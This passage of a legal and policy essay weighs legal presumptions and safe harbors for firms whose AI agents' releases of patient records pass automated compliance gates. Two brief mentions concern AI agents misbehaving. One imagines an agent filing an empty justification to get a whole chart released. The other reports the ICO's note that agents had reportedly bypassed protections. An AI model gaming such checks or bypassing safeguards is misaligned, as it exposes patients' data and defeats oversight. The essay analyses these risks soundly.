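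The standards fell behind schedule, and so did the requirements, which were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The presumption has therefore been tested little in practice. It covers how a company designs and manages a system, so a bank could benefit from it on logging and still have to defend its refusal of a particular loan.

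US states have tried rewarding companies that follow a recognized framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have presumed that a company used reasonable care against discrimination if it did what the act required, such as assessing a system's impact. It would also have given a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, so no court applied either provision. A Texas law in force since January 1, 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's framework or another recognized one. These frameworks describe how to manage risk, so following one is even weaker evidence about a particular release of notes than a passed check is.

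A presumption might add less than the hospital expects, because HHS already has to prove the violation. In federal civil cases, unless a statute provides otherwise, a presumption only requires the other side to produce some evidence against it. The 11 irrelevant notes would probably be enough. To protect the hospital more, Congress could require HHS to meet a higher standard of proof, such as clear and convincing evidence. A presumption helps more where a firm has to prove its own compliance. UK data protection law, for example, requires organizations to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

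A presumption that is accurate for releases in general can also be inaccurate for the ones people dispute. In the earlier example of a classifier for restricted notes, the gate allowed 97,040 releases, of which 20 were unlawful. A presumption that each allowed release was lawful would be right 99.98 percent of the time. If half of the 20 affected patients complain, and one in 5,000 of the other patients complains mistakenly, HHS receives about 29 complaints, of which 10 are justified. The presumption would then be wrong in about a third of the cases where the hospital would use it.

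The same numbers better support reducing routine inspections. An inspector who picked allowed releases at random would find an unlawful one about once in 4,900 tries, so HHS would lose little by checking fewer. It would still need another way to find the ten unlawful releases that nobody complained about, since patients often don't know what a hospital has sent their insurer.

### The Institute for Law and AI's proposal

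*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, goes further than any of these precedents. It suggests benefits for users of approved AI services that range from lighter inspections to conclusive evidence of reasonable care. It assumes that regulators can identify services that let firms comply at an acceptable cost.

The proposal concerns AI that does compliance work, so applying it to a gate extends it. A gate is more predictable than a compliance AI, but it only examines tool calls, whereas the AI could read a month of correspondence and notice that nobody had answered a patient's request. A presumption based on a gate should therefore be limited to duties that a gate can enforce.

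The proposal's conditions also need adapting:

- **Proper use.** For the hospital, this would have to mean that the gate was enforcing the approved version of the policy, and that the agent had no other route to the records. The 17 unmatched exports in October would not qualify.
- **Complete and accurate information.** The proposal doesn't say what happens if a firm gives the system incomplete or misleading information by honest mistake. If a classifier overlooks a restricted note, a strict reading leaves the hospital unprotected, and a lenient one leaves the patient with the loss.
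- **No manipulation.** The proposal denies protection to firms that knowingly manipulate the system, and adds that the system should ideally resist such attempts. But the agent may be the one doing it, for example by filing an empty justification to get an entire chart released. Lawmakers would have to decide whether this counts against a hospital that didn't know.
- **Competition among vendors.** If only a few vendors had approval, they could charge high prices, and mainly richer firms would benefit. The proposal suggests that regulators might approve services only if several vendors qualify. Price matters less for Cedar, which is free, but competition has a second advantage here. If several organizations encode the same duty, a regulator can compare their policies and investigate any differences.

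The paper also illustrates how accurate an approved tool might have to be. It describes a law that would take effect only once software can cheaply automate compliance. The software must decide whether the law covers an AI model, with at most 1 percent false positives and 1 percent false negatives, at a cost of no more than $10,000 per evaluation. These figures are only placeholders. A regulator could set a similar error limit for a gate's identity checks, but not for "minimum necessary", because no list of correct answers exists for it.

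### Conclusive safe harbors

The Privacy Rule already has a safe harbor that a program could largely check. Under section 164.514(b), a hospital can treat health information as no longer identifying anyone if it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most parts of dates. The Privacy Rule then stops restricting what the hospital does with the information. Because HHS wrote the list, a program that checks for the listed identifiers is applying the legal test, and doesn't have to turn a vague standard into numbers. But the hospital loses the protection if it actually knows that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient, and a program that searches for identifiers can't check what the hospital knows.

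A US law on children's online privacy has a safe harbor for guidelines that industry groups write. If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves a group's guidelines after public comment, it treats companies that follow them as complying with its own rule. The group has to monitor its members. In 2021 the FTC removed Aristotle from its list of approved groups after warning that Aristotle might not be monitoring its members closely enough. A hospital association could seek a similar safe harbor for a shared policy, but HHS would need the legal authority to grant it.

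If HHS gave the six-month rule this effect, the patient's complaint would fail provided the hospital had met the conditions. For hospitals using the rule, it would in practice replace "minimum necessary". HHS would then need to correct the rule quickly if it was wrong, and its record on changing rules is poor. Alder (2026) calculates in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* that HHS took five years, 11 months and 6 days to turn its proposed changes to the Privacy Rule into the final rule of November 2026. If a mistake in an approved policy took that long to fix, hospitals could lawfully send insurers too much patient information for years.

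### Legal judgements hidden in software

The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger criticized compliance software in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010). He argued that it lets programmers interpret the law, often without anyone noticing. It presents uncertain risks as precise figures, people tend to trust its results over their own judgement, and outsiders can't easily inspect it. Bamberger thought these problems had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on software to measure their risks.

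A Cedar policy addresses part of this criticism. It is short enough for a lawyer to read, and the hospital can link each rule to its source and the reasoning behind it. But in the code, the six-month limit, which is a guess about what insurers need, would look as authoritative as the coverage dates, which are facts. A regulator could refuse any presumption for a rule unless the hospital discloses who chose each number and why, though someone would still have to check whether those choices were good.

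### Courts that accept the appearance of compliance

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures. These became so common that judges began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

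*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analyzed about 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' compliance structures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power, or when the case turned on something about the employer that the judge couldn't observe directly. Both conditions would hold for the patient. She is one person against a hospital and an insurer, and a judge can't observe how much information was the minimum necessary.

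A gate does more than a complaint procedure in a staff handbook, because it blocks releases and an assessor can replay its decisions. The Office for Civil Rights' refusal to accept adoption documents alone also guards against purely symbolic compliance. But a gate could work perfectly and still be symbolic, in Edelman's terms, with respect to the legal duty. A judge impressed by thousands of correct replays might not notice that they don't show whether six months of notes was too much to release.

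### Regulators who can't check the software

A presumption is rebuttable only if someone has the skills and evidence to rebut it. If HHS has nobody who can replay a Cedar decision or question a schema, it may have to accept the hospital's account, which would make the presumption conclusive in practice. This can happen even at a specialized agency, as when FedRAMP approved a Microsoft product that its own reviewers couldn't vouch for.

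HHS could reduce the problem by hiring outside experts, or by examining one shared policy in depth instead of hundreds of separate ones. Congress could also shift more of the work to the hospital by granting the presumption only if the hospital provides the policy, schema and records in a form that an outsider can replay. These measures help most with the software. To rebut the presumption for the 14 notes, HHS mainly needs someone who knows what insurers require for a hip replacement, and it may already have such people.

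### Blaming the vendor or the agent

If something goes wrong when a hospital uses a vendor's approved gate, the hospital might say that it relied on the vendor, and the vendor might reply that its engine correctly applied the hospital's policy. If the law accepted both excuses, neither would be liable to the patient. The usual solution is to hold the hospital responsible and let it recover money from the vendor if their contract allows. HIPAA already makes a hospital liable for some violations by contractors acting under its control.

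Regulators have been firm about this for AI agents. On October 8, 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said it had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, in some of which agents had reportedly bypassed protections. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

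The ICO had taken the same position in a January 2026 report. The chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* says that agents are not legal entities, even if organizations try to blame them for errors. Another chapter, *Innovation opportunities*, says that agents "must never take actions that break the law". That standard concerns the law (L), not the firm's policy (S), so an agent that broke the law by following a mistaken policy would fail it. The report is not formal guidance, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*.

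Financial regulators agree that firms are responsible for the AI they use. The FCA published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026), and Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. FINRA told US brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks and insurers, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover agents and make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risks.

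The FCA and the ICO work with the UK's competition and communications regulators through a joint forum, the DRCF. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the forum calls for agents to produce auditable records and for humans to be genuinely involved in important decisions. By that standard, the approval of the hospital's privacy officer would count for little if they signed off on every release without reading it.

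The ICO may eventually give such records a more definite role. In October 2026 it asked for evidence on logging, security and which organizations are legally responsible for an agent's use of personal data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Its 30 questions covered tamper-evident logs and ways to identify each agent (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which would be a natural place to specify what a firm gains by keeping good logs.
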